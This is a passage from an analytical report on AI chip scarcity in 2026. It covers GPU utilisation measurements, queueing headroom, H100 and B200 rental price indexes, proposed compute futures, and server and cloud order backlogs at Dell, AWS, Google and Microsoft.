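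In services that answer users' requests, the median chip's processing units were busy only 6% of the time. Generative AI services filled 94% of their chips' memory but used only 5% of the processing units' time. This is an extreme case of the wait for memory that Epoch AI describes. Those chips had no room for another large model. Some chatbots may use more of the processing units' time, since the median was 26% for Qwen, Alibaba's own family of language models.

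Alibaba departments told the researchers that they keep more chips than they normally need so that they can handle daily peaks, equipment failures and special events. Alibaba pays them to lend out these spare chips. A department can put a service on standby for a few hours so that low-priority jobs can use its chips. Services on standby freed up as many as 10,000 chip-hours around midnight, and low-priority jobs used about 90% of the chip time offered.

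A job that needs eight chips in one server cannot use eight idle chips in eight different servers. For a job that needed eight chips and 128 ordinary processor cores, 28% of the fleet's idle chips were unusable because they were in servers without enough idle chips or free cores. The chips used for a large model must also exchange data quickly, which works best when they are all connected to the same network switch. The idle H20s, a model that Nvidia made for China, could have hosted 32 jobs of 128 chips each, but only 17 if each job had to stay behind one switch. For the older A100s, the number fell from 8 to 0. In a fleet like this, a developer who wants to train a large model may be unable to use any of the few per cent of chips that are unassigned.

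*Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (Li, 2026), a separate study from Louisiana State University published in September, used the same records to estimate how much electricity the fleet could stop using at short notice. Chips with no job accounted for only 1.6% of the power that the computing equipment drew. Li concluded that, because nearly all the chips were assigned, low reported utilisation does not imply "an equally large pool of powered-off hardware".

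The 1.6% is modelled, because the records contain no power readings, and it understates the number of idle chips. In the model, an idle chip draws about a fifth of its rated power, so 1.6% is consistent with 5–7% of the chips having no job. That is still far fewer idle chips than a reading of 6% seems to imply.

Li also found that the amount of flexible capacity depends on how long it is needed. Low-priority work that Alibaba could suspend immediately drew 3.5 megawatts on average, about 12% of the power that all jobs used. But with 95% reliability, the operator could release only 2.5 megawatts for one hour and 1.9 for a full day. Usable spare compute probably also shrinks the longer it is needed, because a training run that lasts for weeks can make little use of capacity that is free for an hour at midnight.

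At Alibaba, half of all jobs started within a second, and nine in ten high-priority tasks started within 101 seconds. These short waits are weak evidence that departments had all the compute they wanted, because each department has a quota and cannot request more chips than it allows. Any demand beyond the quota never reaches the queue.

### Chips that hold a program but do no work

A chip can also be idle while a program is loaded on it. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (Lei, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) recorded the activity of 756 chips in a university cluster every second for 31 days in February and March 2026. It counted a chip as "execution-idle" if, for at least five seconds, a program was loaded but processing and memory activity stayed below 5% and almost no data moved in or out.

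In jobs that lasted two hours or more, the chips were active for 61% of the time that users held them. For another 15% they were execution-idle, meaning that a program was loaded but the chip did nothing. For the remaining 24%, no program was loaded, often because the job was still downloading data or preparing files. Loaded chips were therefore idle about a fifth of the time (15 out of 76). A tool that counts any loaded program as running time would show 76% of assigned hours for this cluster, while the share of hours with visible activity would be 61%.

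About half of these pauses followed a transfer of data between the chip and the rest of its server, and another 17% followed network traffic. The chips were probably waiting for slower parts of the system, so faster storage or better software might have reduced the pauses, but adding chips would not have removed them. The idle chips still used a lot of electricity. One chip model drew about 110 watts while a loaded program did nothing, compared with 35 watts with no program loaded, so it would be hard to tell light work from none by measuring power.

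University clusters run many experiments and short jobs, and the researchers do not present their figures as typical of industry. To see whether the pauses occur elsewhere, they replayed request patterns from OpenAI, Alibaba's Qwen and Microsoft's Azure on a small set of chips running an older open model. Execution-idle periods used 7% to 65% of the energy, depending on the pattern. This range is wide and comes from one model on one type of chip, so it shows that bursts of requests leave gaps but not how large the gaps are at any particular company.

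### The 5% figure

The most widely quoted utilisation figure of 2026, a GPU average of 5%, is much lower than any fleet average above. It comes from Cast AI's (2026) third annual report on Kubernetes, a popular system for running programs on rented servers. Laurent Gil, Cast AI's president, made the stronger claim in its press release that "95% of GPU capacity is doing nothing."

The 5% figure comes from direct measurements taken from January 2025 to April 2026. They covered about 23,000 clusters belonging to organisations that rent servers from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, according to Knowles (2026), in *Cast AI report finds 5% GPU use in Kubernetes clusters*. Cast AI sells software that cuts waste in such clusters, and it took the measurements before the organisations switched that software on. The sample therefore consists of companies that later used its product, and an unusual number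 of them probably had waste to cut. Cast AI also has a commercial interest in reporting low use. The measurements may still be accurate, and Alibaba's 6% for its online services suggests that very low readings are common where companies keep chips ready for occasional requests.

Gil's conclusion does not follow from the figure. Alibaba's chips running generative AI services showed 5% processing use, but their memory was nearly full, so low processing use does not mean there is room for another program. Cast AI does show that sharing works in some cases. In one cluster, software that let several small programs share each chip met the same demand with 25 to 75 chips instead of about 100. Ordinary companies' clusters therefore have some slack, but far less than 95%.

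Cast AI's explanation is also a reason not to read the figure as a sign of a glut. Companies size their clusters for peak demand, and Gil writes that they keep chips they barely use because replacements take a long time to arrive and they might not get the capacity back. On this account, the shortage itself lowers utilisation, and the average might rise if supply became plentiful, because companies could safely return idle chips.

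None of this describes the companies that build the most advanced models. Cast AI sampled customers of cloud companies in many industries, most of which run AI as a small part of their business. Its example of good practice is a cluster of 136 H200s, which reached 49%. Frontier developers operate hundreds of thousands of chips, employ engineers to keep them busy, and can fill quiet hours with training and research. They may still use a small share of their chips' arithmetic capacity, as xAI apparently did, but the 5% figure is not evidence of that. TechRadar's *Why 95% of enterprise GPUs sit idle*, an opinion piece, cites the 5% as evidence that the large AI companies hoard chips they do not use. Its author works for io.net, which connects owners of idle chips with people who want to rent them.

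### Why services keep headroom

A service with users waiting cannot run its machines all the time without making the users wait very long. The simplest model in queueing theory shows why. Suppose that requests arrive at random at one machine, which handles them one at a time. Each takes *s* seconds on average, with random variation, and the machine is busy for a share *u* of the time. A new request must wait for all the requests already there, so its average wait is

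*W* = *L* × *s*,

where *L* is the average number of requests waiting or in progress. That number equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time a request spends in the system, which is *W* + *s*. Since the arrival rate multiplied by *s* is just *u*, the first equation becomes *W* = *u*(*W* + *s*), and solving for *W* gives

*W* = *s* × *u*/(1 − *u*).

| Share of time in use (*u*) | Average wait, in multiples of *s* | Average wait if a request takes 10 seconds |
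|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 10 seconds |
| 70% | 2.3 | 23 seconds |
| 80% | 4.0 | 40 seconds |
| 90% | 9.0 | 90 seconds |
| 95% | 19.0 | 190 seconds |

Raising utilization from 70% to 90% lets the machine serve 29% more users but nearly quadruples the average wait. When Lei and colleagues tried to reduce idle time by directing requests to fewer chips, they saved energy, but responses became substantially slower.

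Real services have shorter waits than the formula predicts because they have many machines. If ten machines take requests from one queue and are busy 90% of the time, the average wait in the same model is about 0.7 times a request's duration, instead of 9 times. Servers for language models also work on several requests at once, and can accept more if they write each answer more slowly. So a very large service does not need to leave 30% of its chips idle because of random arrivals alone.

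Daily peaks affect a large service just as much as a small one, because all the machines are busy at the same time. If demand in the busiest hour is 1.3 times the average, a service that averages 70% is 91% busy at the peak. In the single-machine model, users would then wait ten times as long as a request takes. To stay below 80% at the peak, an operator would have to keep the average below about 62%. By that standard, a service at 70% has about an eighth fewer chips than it needs, although it appears to have 30% to spare.

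Reserves for failures reduce the safe level further. If a service runs in three equal data centres and must survive the loss of one, the other two have to take over its load, so none can safely exceed 67% utilisation. With two data centres the limit is 50%. The Federal Reserve's definition of sustainable output would exclude these reserves from capacity, and an operator that used them for extra customers would put service to its existing customers at risk.

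A service running at 70% utilisation has chips free at night, but only for work that can wait or users who are willing to move to those hours. Some developers offer off-peak discounts for this reason. Alibaba fills the free hours with batch jobs, which would raise utilisation without reducing the headroom for users.

Research and training clusters don't have to answer users within seconds, and developers deliberately keep their queues of experiments full. An assignment rate of 95% is normal there and does not prove a shortage. A rate of 70% would suggest real slack, or idle chips in blocks too small for the queued jobs. An arithmetic share of 70%, however, would be well above the range that Nvidia's engineers consider healthy, and close to the 74% ceiling that the clock speed set in their H100 test.

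## What rented computing costs

Rental prices are a better guide than counts of busy chips to what a company would pay for one more chip, because companies that want more compute than they own have to outbid one another for it. Large clouds, neoclouds and marketplaces (websites where many owners list their machines) rent out AI chips on demand or under contracts of up to five years. Several firms publish indexes of these prices, but the figures disagree. In October 2026, published prices for an hour on an H100 ranged from $2.74 to $5.97.

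### How a shortage raises the rent

Because new chips take at least seven months to make and install, a jump in demand raises rents until enough would-be renters give up or make do with fewer chips. How far they rise depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which renters cut back when the price goes up by 1%. If the elasticity is a constant *e*, and demand at the old rent has grown by a factor *g* while the stock has not changed,

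new rent = old rent × *g*^(1/*e*).

If renters suddenly want 20% more chips than there are, the rent rises by 10% when the price elasticity of demand is 2, and by 44% when it is 0.5. So the size of a price rise is a poor guide to how many chips are missing unless one also knows how much renters cut back as prices rise.

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) puts the price elasticity of demand at the low end. It argues that AI tools return many times what they cost, so rents could rise much further before users cut back. The evidence comes largely from the firm's own experience and that of its contacts, and the firm has a stake in the market because it helps AI developers find chips to rent.

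Rents can also rise when chips are plentiful. *Locational Marginal Pricing of Compute* (2026) models data centres on a power grid and works out the price of a single request. Leaving out some details, the formula is

price = network cost + energy used × (local electricity price + power premium) + chip time × chip premium.

The premiums for power and chips are shadow prices, so each is zero unless the site has run out of that resource. An operator with spare chips but no spare power would therefore charge more, as would one with too few chips. If the site has enough of both, the price falls to the cost of the network and the energy.

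### The least an owner will accept

*Who Pays for Thinking?* (2026), a paper on cloud contracts, assumes that a server with eight AI chips costs $285,000 and that networking and storage add 18%. The server price is between the median asking prices for a refurbished H100 server ($246,000) and a new one ($324,438) in Hashrate Index's *Introducing The AI Hardware Price Index*. The table spreads these costs over every hour of the year and adds electricity at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour for a server running at full power. A real owner also has some running costs besides energy.

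| Cost | Per chip-hour | Does the owner save it by switching off? |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase, paid off over five years at 9.33% interest | $1.24 | No |
| Hosting (space, cooling and a power connection) | $0.29 | Only once the hosting contract ends |
| Upkeep, at 3.5% of the purchase cost a year | $0.17 | Partly |
| Electricity | $0.21 | Yes |
| Total | $1.91 | |

Switching the chip off saves at most the electricity and upkeep, or $0.38 an hour, so the owner does better by renting it out at any price above that. In October 2025 a one-year H100 contract cost about $1.70 an hour. At that rent, an owner with these costs lost $0.21 an hour, but would have lost $1.53 by switching the chip off. Selling the server would not have taken the chip out of use, because the buyer would have faced the same choice.

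Low rents discourage companies from buying more chips, but owners keep running the ones they already have. Rents would have to fall by more than three quarters from their October 2025 level before owners with these costs started switching off H100s. An owner short of power might retire them sooner to make room for chips that do more work per watt.

Chips can also sit idle while rents are healthy. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* reports that on 1 March 2026 only 74% of the A100s listed by on-demand providers had a renter. The A100 is the generation before the H100. SemiAnalysis explains that these providers usually keep their price fixed for long periods and let the number of renters vary. This can be sensible. A provider that rents out 74 of its 100 chips at $2.00 an hour earns $148 an hour. If it had to cut the price to $1.60 to rent out 90, it would earn $144 and pay for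 more electricity.

By September, occupancy had reached 90%, even though providers were listing 13% more A100s, and Ornn's spot price index for the chip had risen 20%. The occupancy and listing figures imply that customers were renting about 37% more A100s than in March, which is much stronger growth in demand than the price alone would have suggested. SemiAnalysis considers occupancy a better day-to-day indicator than price in the on-demand market, but outsiders rarely see occupancy data.

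### How the indexes are built

SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers every month about one-year H100 rental contracts and publishes the range that covers the middle half of the answers. It checks the answers against actual deals, including a few it arranged. It follows contracts because most rental business is done under private agreements of six months or more, whose prices are not posted online. The weakness of a survey is that sellers have some interest in reporting high prices and buyers low ones.

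Ornn, a start-up that also arranges rentals, bases its Compute Price Index on completed spot rentals. *Investing in Ornn*, by a16z crypto, an investor in the company, contrasts this with indexes that collect list prices from websites. Completed rentals show what customers paid, though short rentals are often for capacity left over after the long contracts. Compute Desk (2026) also uses completed deals, but for capacity that customers reserve in bulk.

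Silicon Data (2025) launched its daily H100 index with 3.5 million price points from rental platforms, which it adjusts for differences between machines. A guide to its indexes, *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, explains that the company tracks neoclouds and marketplaces separately from the largest clouds because scarcity shows up first in smaller sellers' prices. SemiAnalysis also has a second, hourly index, which its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes as a weighted average of cloud and marketplace prices that gives the largest clouds more weight and is blended with contract surveys for the H100.

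The choice of weights can change a price index considerably. CF Benchmarks' *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026), a draft method for an index of advertised prices, weights each quote equally but caps any one provider at 25% of the total. The other providers share the excess in proportion to their number of quotes. Suppose provider A lists 60 machines at $2, B lists 20 at $3, C lists 10 at $4, and D and E list five each at $3. The plain average is $2.50. The cap reduces A's weight from 60% to 25% and multiplies everyone else's by 1.875, so the index is $2.94. B's weight rises to 37.5%, above the cap, because the formula applies the cap only once.

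To filter out errors, the draft also drops a provider from the index if its average price moves by more than 33% from its last accepted reading, and readmits it once its price is within 30% of the median of the others. This catches typing mistakes, but in a real price spike the index would first drop the providers that raise their prices fastest, and it would lag until the other providers caught up.

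### Why one chip has several prices

The table shows reported prices for an hour on an H100 in the autumn of 2026. The first and third rows come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), and the second from Al Bayan's *بورصة شيكاغو تدرج قدرات الحوسبة في المشتقات المالية*. The fourth and fifth rows are advertised prices from Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026). The last row is what Amazon's cloud charged for reserved blocks of time, according to Westenberg's *Is Compute the New Oil?* (2026).

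| Source | What it counts | Price per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Index of completed rentals | Neocloud rentals, with larger ones weighted more | $2.74 (16 October) |
| Silicon Data | Adjusted platform prices | $2.77 (October) |
| Median of advertised rates | 36 on-demand listings from 34 providers | $3.53 (12–18 October, provisional) |
| Sarı, reserved | Listings that require a commitment | $3.26 (November) |
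| Sarı, on demand | Listings with no commitment | $3.92 (November) |
| Amazon Capacity Blocks | One large cloud's own price | $5.97 (October) |

Weighting alone could produce the gap between $2.74 and $3.53, even if renters were not winning large discounts. Suppose three providers advertise $2.50, $3.50 and $4.50, and customers rent 100, 20 and 5 chips from them at those prices. The median advertised price is $3.50, but the average weighted by volume is $2.74. The average is lower because cheap providers do most of the business, while the median gives every provider equal weight, however few customers it has.

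Discounts probably explain some of the rest, since SemiAnalysis notes that renters may not pay posted prices. Some listed chips may also be unavailable. Sarı could confirm H100 availability for only 30% of listings, though stock was unknown for many of the others. EconoTimes warns that the two October figures cover different data and periods, so the 79-cent gap between them has no clear meaning. Silicon Data's index gave nearly the same figure as the completed rentals although it uses platform prices, which suggests that the choice of sellers matters at least as much as the difference between asking and paid prices.

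Prices vary widely between sellers. On 5 November 2026, advertised on-demand prices for the H200 ranged from $2.09 at Beam to $13.78 at Microsoft Azure, more than a sixfold difference, though the machines differ in networking, processors, region and service guarantees. For chips of the H100's generation, spot capacity, which the provider can take back at short notice, cost about 46% less than on-demand capacity. Two accurate price trackers could easily differ eightfold on the same day if one followed the cheapest spot machines and the other followed the most expensive on-demand ones.

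### The H100 from 2023 to October 2026

SemiAnalysis has the longest consistent record of H100 rents. The table compares its survey of one-year contracts with its composite index.

| Period | One-year contracts | Composite index |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $2.65–3.30 | $6.62 |
| First quarter of 2024 | $2.50–3.10 | $5.78 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $3.91 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.84 |
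| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $2.82 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.80 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | not available |

The very high rents of the first shortage were for short rentals. Al Bayan gives a peak of $8 an hour in early 2024, though SemiAnalysis's composite was already falling by then. Neither figure is close to what a customer with a one-year contract paid. Contract rents then fell for about two years. SemiAnalysis's *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* reported that on-demand prices dropped sharply within a single month of 2024. Sellers had plenty of chips and competed to rent them out, and most of the industry expected H100 rents to keep falling as newer Blackwell chips arrived.

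The midpoint of the survey's range rose 38%, from the often-quoted low of $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis attributes the increase mainly to AI agents and to image and video generation. Memory prices also pushed up the cost of servers, so some operators delayed or abandoned new data centres, which reduced the supply of chips to rent. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rate they had signed two or three years earlier.

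The composite index slipped only from $2.84 to $2.80 over the same five months, so it barely reflected the shortage. It leans towards large clouds, whose posted prices rarely change, and SemiAnalysis notes that posted prices often move only after the contract market has. By February the SemiAnalysis survey listed on-demand H100s as sold out, so customers could not rent them at the posted price.

According to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), a Russian news report, spot rents for the H100 and B200 in Ornn's data fell to about 23% below their January level in the first quarter of 2026 and began to recover only in April and May. In the same quarter, contract rents rose by about a third and posted prices were flat. Tunguz (2026), a venture investor, wrote that spring that the spot market leads contract prices by about 90 days, but in early 2026 contracts seem to have moved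 first. The 23% figure should be treated with some caution because the Russian report misstates another set of Ornn's figures. However, Tunguz's figures also show a low B200 price, $2.31 in early March, when SemiAnalysis was saying that it was nearly impossible to find one to rent.

Spot rents then climbed steeply. Sternstein (2026) showed in *Charts of the Week*, a newsletter from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, that by 23 October every chip in Ornn's series cost more to rent than in January, including the A100, which Nvidia announced in 2020. Asianet Newsable gives the increases as 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100. The Russian report gives 143% for the H200 and 54% for the H100, but its figures appear to measure how far rents exceeded what they would have been if the chips had lost value steadily over six years. Sternstein puts that gap at between 9% and 143%.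 Andreessen Horowitz has invested in Ornn, but rents clearly rose. Amazon raised its Capacity Block price for the H100 by 15% between August and October, and the index of completed rentals rose 4.6% in the 30 days to 16 October.

Even after these increases, renting an H100 cost about a third of the $8 peak. The 2026 shortage was not necessarily a third as severe, because the H100 was the best chip most customers could rent in early 2024 but was two generations behind by late 2026.

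### What else moves the rent

A new generation of chips can lower the rent for an older one even if nothing is idle. Suppose a B200 does 2.5 times as much of some job as an H100 and costs $4 an hour. A customer who can use either will pay no more than $1.60 an hour for the H100. If B200s become scarce and their rent doubles, the H100's rent can rise to $3.20 although its own supply has not changed. Rents for the two chips do move together, but loosely. Tunguz found that the rent gap between the B200 and the H200 shrank to $0.28 by November 2025, when many new B200s reached the market, and widened to $1.80 in April 2026. He also linked jumps in the B200's price to releases of major AI models, but this is weak evidence because models come out so often that some release will fall near almost any price rise.

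New chip generations also distort average rents across chips. Sarı reports that the median on-demand rent for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. Much of the increase comes from the addition of the B200 and B300, which have medians of $7.99 and $9.32 and were hardly on the rental market two years earlier.

Contract length matters almost as much as the chip. In Ornn's estimates from August 2026, a five-year H100 contract cost 59.8% of the one-month rate per hour and a three-year contract 68.2%. Because each rate is an average over the whole contract, the fourth and fifth years must cost

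(60 × 59.8% − 36 × 68.2%) ÷ 24 = 47.2%

of the one-month rate. On these estimates the market expected H100 rents to roughly halve within five years. For the A100 the equivalent figure was 74%, perhaps because it had already lost most of its value. These are analysts' estimates and not prices at which anyone could sign a contract.

Discounts for longer leases were much smaller in China. SMM's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* reported that in October 2026 a provider in the east quoted 84,000 yuan a month for a five-year lease on an H100 server, though no deal had yet been signed. The quote works out to about 14.58 yuan, or roughly $2, per chip-hour, which is 3.4% less than a one-year quote in the north-west. Ornn's estimates put the gap between one-year and five-year prices at 31%. Chinese companies cannot count on cheap replacements, which may be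 why sellers there see less risk that the chips will lose their value.

Most indexes track the rental price of a single chip, so a low price may reflect scattered machines that, like Alibaba's leftover chips, are of little use for a large training run. In March 2026 SemiAnalysis found it hard to rent even 64 H100s or H200s together, and half the providers it asked had none available. The single-chip price is about right for a developer that runs many small experiments.

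Trading is also thin. The advertised median for October came from 36 listings. When SMM reported the five-year quote, its 19 Chinese indexes had not moved for four trading days. An index can stay flat because supply and demand are in balance or because nobody is trading. Under the CF Benchmarks draft, the index repeats its previous value if fewer than five providers pass the checks. A handful of desperate customers can set a spot price that almost nobody else pays. In March SemiAnalysis saw customers competing to pay $14 an hour for B200s on Amazon's spot market, about six times Ornn's figure for early that month.

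No public index includes the largest deals. AI developers dominate the market for four- and five-year contracts, which often cover 24,000 chips or more. Tunguz (2026), in *How Large is the AI Circle?*, calculated SpaceX's negotiated rent from its stock market filing at about $5.27 per chip-hour. Ornn's spot price for the B200 was $8.77 on 20 October. The two prices may not refer to the same chip model, but a developer that signed early and in bulk can pay far less than the index price, so its bills are a poor measure of current scarcity.

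In judging a developer's spare capacity, the market rent matters more than what the developer pays, because a company that could sublet its chips for $2.74 an hour presumably values its own use of them at $2.74 or more. SemiAnalysis has heard of renters who divide up their clusters and sublet them. If contracts forbid subletting, or nobody would take the awkward blocks that are free, the market rent sets no lower limit on how much the developer values using the chips.

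### What compute futures would add

A futures contract sets a price today for a trade at a later date. Three groups planned futures on chip rents for American exchanges in 2026. The exchange operator CME would use Silicon Data's indexes for the H100 and B200, with an intended start date of 5 October (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*). Intercontinental Exchange would use Ornn's index (Chowdhry, 2026, *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts*), and Nodal Exchange would use Compute Desk's. All three would settle in cash, so buyers would not receive any computing time.

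*From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) gives the size of a CME contract as 730 chip-hours, equivalent to renting one chip for an average month. A company that expects to rent 1,000 H100s for a month next year could buy 1,000 contracts at, say, $2.80 per chip-hour. If the index has reached $3.50 by then, the contracts pay $0.70 × 730 × 1,000 = $511,000, which covers the extra rent if the company's own price has risen by the same amount. If its provider has raised the price by $1.00 instead, the company is still $219,000 short. Given how far the H100 indexes diverged in early 2026, the gap between the index and a company's own price could be large. A neocloud could sell contracts to protect itself against falling rents.

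For outsiders, the main benefit of compute futures would be a public price for compute at future dates. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, sees today's rental prices as fragmented and hidden in private deals, according to Mondaq's *CFTC Seeks Comment On Listing Of Compute Derivatives* (2026). CME plans contracts up to 36 months ahead, according to Al Bayan. If traders thought the shortage would end in 2028, H100 futures for that year should fall relative to nearer ones. Some decline is normal as chips age, so the useful sign would be a change in how steeply prices fall from one contract date to the next. Futures prices also include payment for risk, so they are imperfect forecasts.

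Compute may not be uniform enough to trade through futures contracts. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) argues that Nvidia replaces its chips every 18 to 24 months, so a chip may be outdated by the time a 12-month contract expires, and that Nvidia's market share of over 80% gives it great influence over prices. Settling in cash avoids delivering an old chip, but the contracts would still depend on a price index based on few trades. American law requires a settlement price that is reliable, timely and drawn from a market with enough trading. Al Bayan reports that traders tried to create a market in internet bandwidth in 1999, could not agree on a standard unit, and gave up when Enron, the market's main backer, collapsed.

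The American launches of GPU futures have stalled. Campbell reported in September that CME would not have approval in time for its planned October start (*Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*). Srinivasan (2026) reported that the CFTC had received more than 100 responses to its request for comments (*CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*). According to Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?*, neither CME nor Intercontinental Exchange had approval in early November, and two investors had turned down deals in the field, partly because they doubted that the compute shortage would last.

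Compute futures came to Europe first. On 3 December, Compute Desk announced futures that settle against its reserved-capacity indexes for the H100, H200, B200 and B300, on a trading venue under Cypriot supervision that is open to professional members. The indexes track the bulk deals that matter most to developers, so if enough people trade there, a futures price for next summer would be more informative than a spot rent.

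## Order backlogs, waiting times and sold-out claims

Open-market rental prices for chips can change within weeks. Server makers and sellers of multi-year cloud contracts adjust their prices more slowly, so when demand exceeds what they can deliver, many customers wait. Companies report these queues much more readily than how heavily their chips are used, because a long queue usually pleases shareholders.

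### How a queue forms

Suppose a manufacturer can deliver 100 servers a quarter and customers want 130 at its current price. If it keeps that price, its backlog grows by 30 servers a quarter and reaches 120 after a year, more than it can deliver in a quarter. It could instead raise the price until customers wanted only 100. By the same arithmetic as for rents, that would take an increase of 14% if the price elasticity of demand is 2, and 69% if it is 0.5.

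Few suppliers raise prices enough to clear the queue. Signed orders often fix the price, and a supplier that charges whatever a desperate customer will pay may lose that customer when the shortage ends. According to the summary of Amazon's July investor call in Statementdog's *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, new long-term contracts will reflect the rising cost of components, but passing on those costs may not be enough to clear the queue. A shortage can therefore appear as a higher price, a queue, or both, and a queue that shrinks just after a large price rise is weak evidence that supply has improved.

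Lead time, the wait between placing an order and receiving it, is the most direct measure of a queue. It includes the time needed for manufacture and installation, which remains even when nobody else is waiting. A backlog is the value of orders or contracts that a company has signed but not yet delivered. It is measured in dollars, so it rises with prices as well as with the number of machines on order. Advance booking is the share of future capacity that customers have already reserved. Once that share reaches 100%, it cannot rise, however many customers the seller turns away.

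### Dell's order book

Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961, links a queue's length to the wait. The average number of items in a queue equals the rate at which they leave multiplied by the average time each one spends there. Rearranged,

wait = backlog ÷ delivery rate.

Dell Technologies, one of the largest makers of AI servers, had $132.3 billion of unfilled AI server orders at the end of October 2026. Its AI server revenue for the quarter was $22.0 billion, so the backlog equals about six quarters of revenue.

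Dell's figures from a year earlier allow a test of this method. In October 2025 the backlog was $18.4 billion, according to Blocks and Files' *Dell surfs AI server wave in Q3, storage was a wipeout* (2025), and quarterly AI server revenue was about $5.6 billion, so the formula estimated that the backlog would take 3.3 quarters to clear. Dell then forecast $9.4 billion of AI server shipments for the next quarter, and its later results imply that it came close. Its current full-year forecast implies another $32.5 billion in the two quarters after that. If Dell filled orders in the sequence it received them, it cleared the October 2025 backlog in about 1.6 quarters, about half the estimated time.

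The estimate was too long because deliveries were growing quickly. Dell expects about $23.5 billion of AI server revenue in the current quarter. If deliveries keep rising at that pace, about 7% a quarter, Dell will clear today's backlog in 4.9 quarters. If they double over the next year, it will take 4.2 quarters.

Customers' own schedules also inflate the figure. According to Observer, a business news site, the orders cover nearly 100 sites, each of which needs power and cooling before it can take delivery. Some buyers would therefore be waiting for their own buildings even if Dell had the servers ready. Clarke, Dell's vice chairman, said in November that no customers had asked to reschedule, which is some evidence that late buildings are not yet a serious problem. Rising prices inflate the figure too. If the average server on order costs 15% more than the average server Dell delivered last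 quarter, the backlog is only 5.2 quarters' worth of machines.

The formula is also too optimistic for other reasons. Little's law describes a queue in which orders arrive about as fast as they leave, but Dell took $60.2 billion of new orders in the quarter, 2.7 times what it delivered. Dell also doesn't have to serve customers in order, so a small buyer could easily wait longer than a large one. In late November, the Financial Times reported that Dell had told buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that it could not ship their server orders, because Nvidia had told its partners to hold shipments while they worked through new American export rules. Dell has not disclosed how much of its backlog those orders make up.

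Order backlogs do not include all demand. Dell's chief executive, Michael Dell, told investors in September that he was "uninterested" in supplying specialist cloud companies that had no customer contracts of their own. For buyers that Dell accepts, four or five quarters seems a better estimate of the wait than six, although last year's estimate was off by more than that difference.

### What cloud backlogs count

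Cloud companies report much larger backlogs, which need more careful reading because they consist mostly of services that customers will use over several years. The table shows contracts that each company had signed but not yet recorded as revenue. The 2025 and mid-2026 figures for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, come from Computer Weekly's *AWS hails return to accelerated growth with Q3 results* (2025) and Millward (2026), in *Amazon Q2 Earnings*. Google's come from NDTV Profit's *Alphabet Sales Beat Estimates On Google Cloud Unit Growth* and Hsiao (2026), in *Alphabet 2Q26*. The September 2026 figures come from Sean (2026), in *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud*, an article for investors that took them from company filings. Microsoft's 2025 figure is calculated from the 73% growth it has reported since.

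| | September 2025 | June 2026 | September 2026 | When the September 2026 contracts fall due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | $200 billion | $496 billion | About $578 billion | 6.1 years left on average |
| Google Cloud | $155 billion | $514 billion | $560.8 billion | Just over 55% within two years |
| Microsoft | About $390 billion | $678 billion | $677 billion | 2.3 years on average |

The rows are not comparable. Amazon counts only contracts with an original term of more than a year, and Alphabet, Google's parent, leaves out contracts the customer can cancel, as Sean (2026) explains in *Cloud Commitment vs Deferred Revenue*. Microsoft's figure covers all its commercial products, including office software.

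Longer contracts can raise a backlog with no change in the number of chips or in what customers do with them. Suppose a cloud company sells $10 billion of computing a year, all under contract, with renewals spread evenly over time. If contracts last two years, the average contract has one year left and the backlog is $10 billion. If customers switch to six-year contracts, the average contract eventually has three years left and the backlog is $30 billion, even though the company's data centres are as full as before.

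Part of the growth in AWS's backlog came from longer contracts. Tunguz cites an Amazon filing that puts the company's long-term commitments, mostly for AWS, at $364 billion in March 2026, with an average of 5.5 years remaining. By September the total had grown 59%. Dividing each total by its average remaining life gives roughly $66 billion a year in March and $95 billion in September, a rise of only 43%. This correction is rough because it assumes even spending over each contract, whereas large AI contracts usually start small and grow.

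In February, OpenAI agreed to buy another $100 billion of computing from AWS over eight years, according to Observer's *Why Andy Jassy Is Building AWS Faster Than Its Sales Are Growing* (2026). That averages $12.5 billion a year, so a two-year contract at the same rate would have added only $25 billion to the backlog.

Longer contracts are partly a sign of shortage, because customers who expect to find chips easily have little reason to commit for eight years. However, sellers also want long contracts so they can borrow against them or recover the cost of a building.

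Applying Little's law to AWS's backlog as though customers were waiting for servers greatly overstates the wait. AWS earned $46.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Amazon, 2026), so its backlog is worth 12.6 quarters of revenue. But few customers are waiting three years for their first chip, because most of the backlog is for use they did not want before 2029.

The part of a backlog that falls due soon is more useful. Google has promised at least $308 billion of services and equipment over the next two years (55% of $560.8 billion), or about $154 billion a year. Its cloud business now brings in $30.7 billion a quarter, or $123 billion a year, so Google must deliver about 25% more than that on average to honour contracts it has already signed. Cloud revenue rose 103% in a year, so Google can readily do that, but these contracts leave less room for new customers than the current size of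 the business would suggest.

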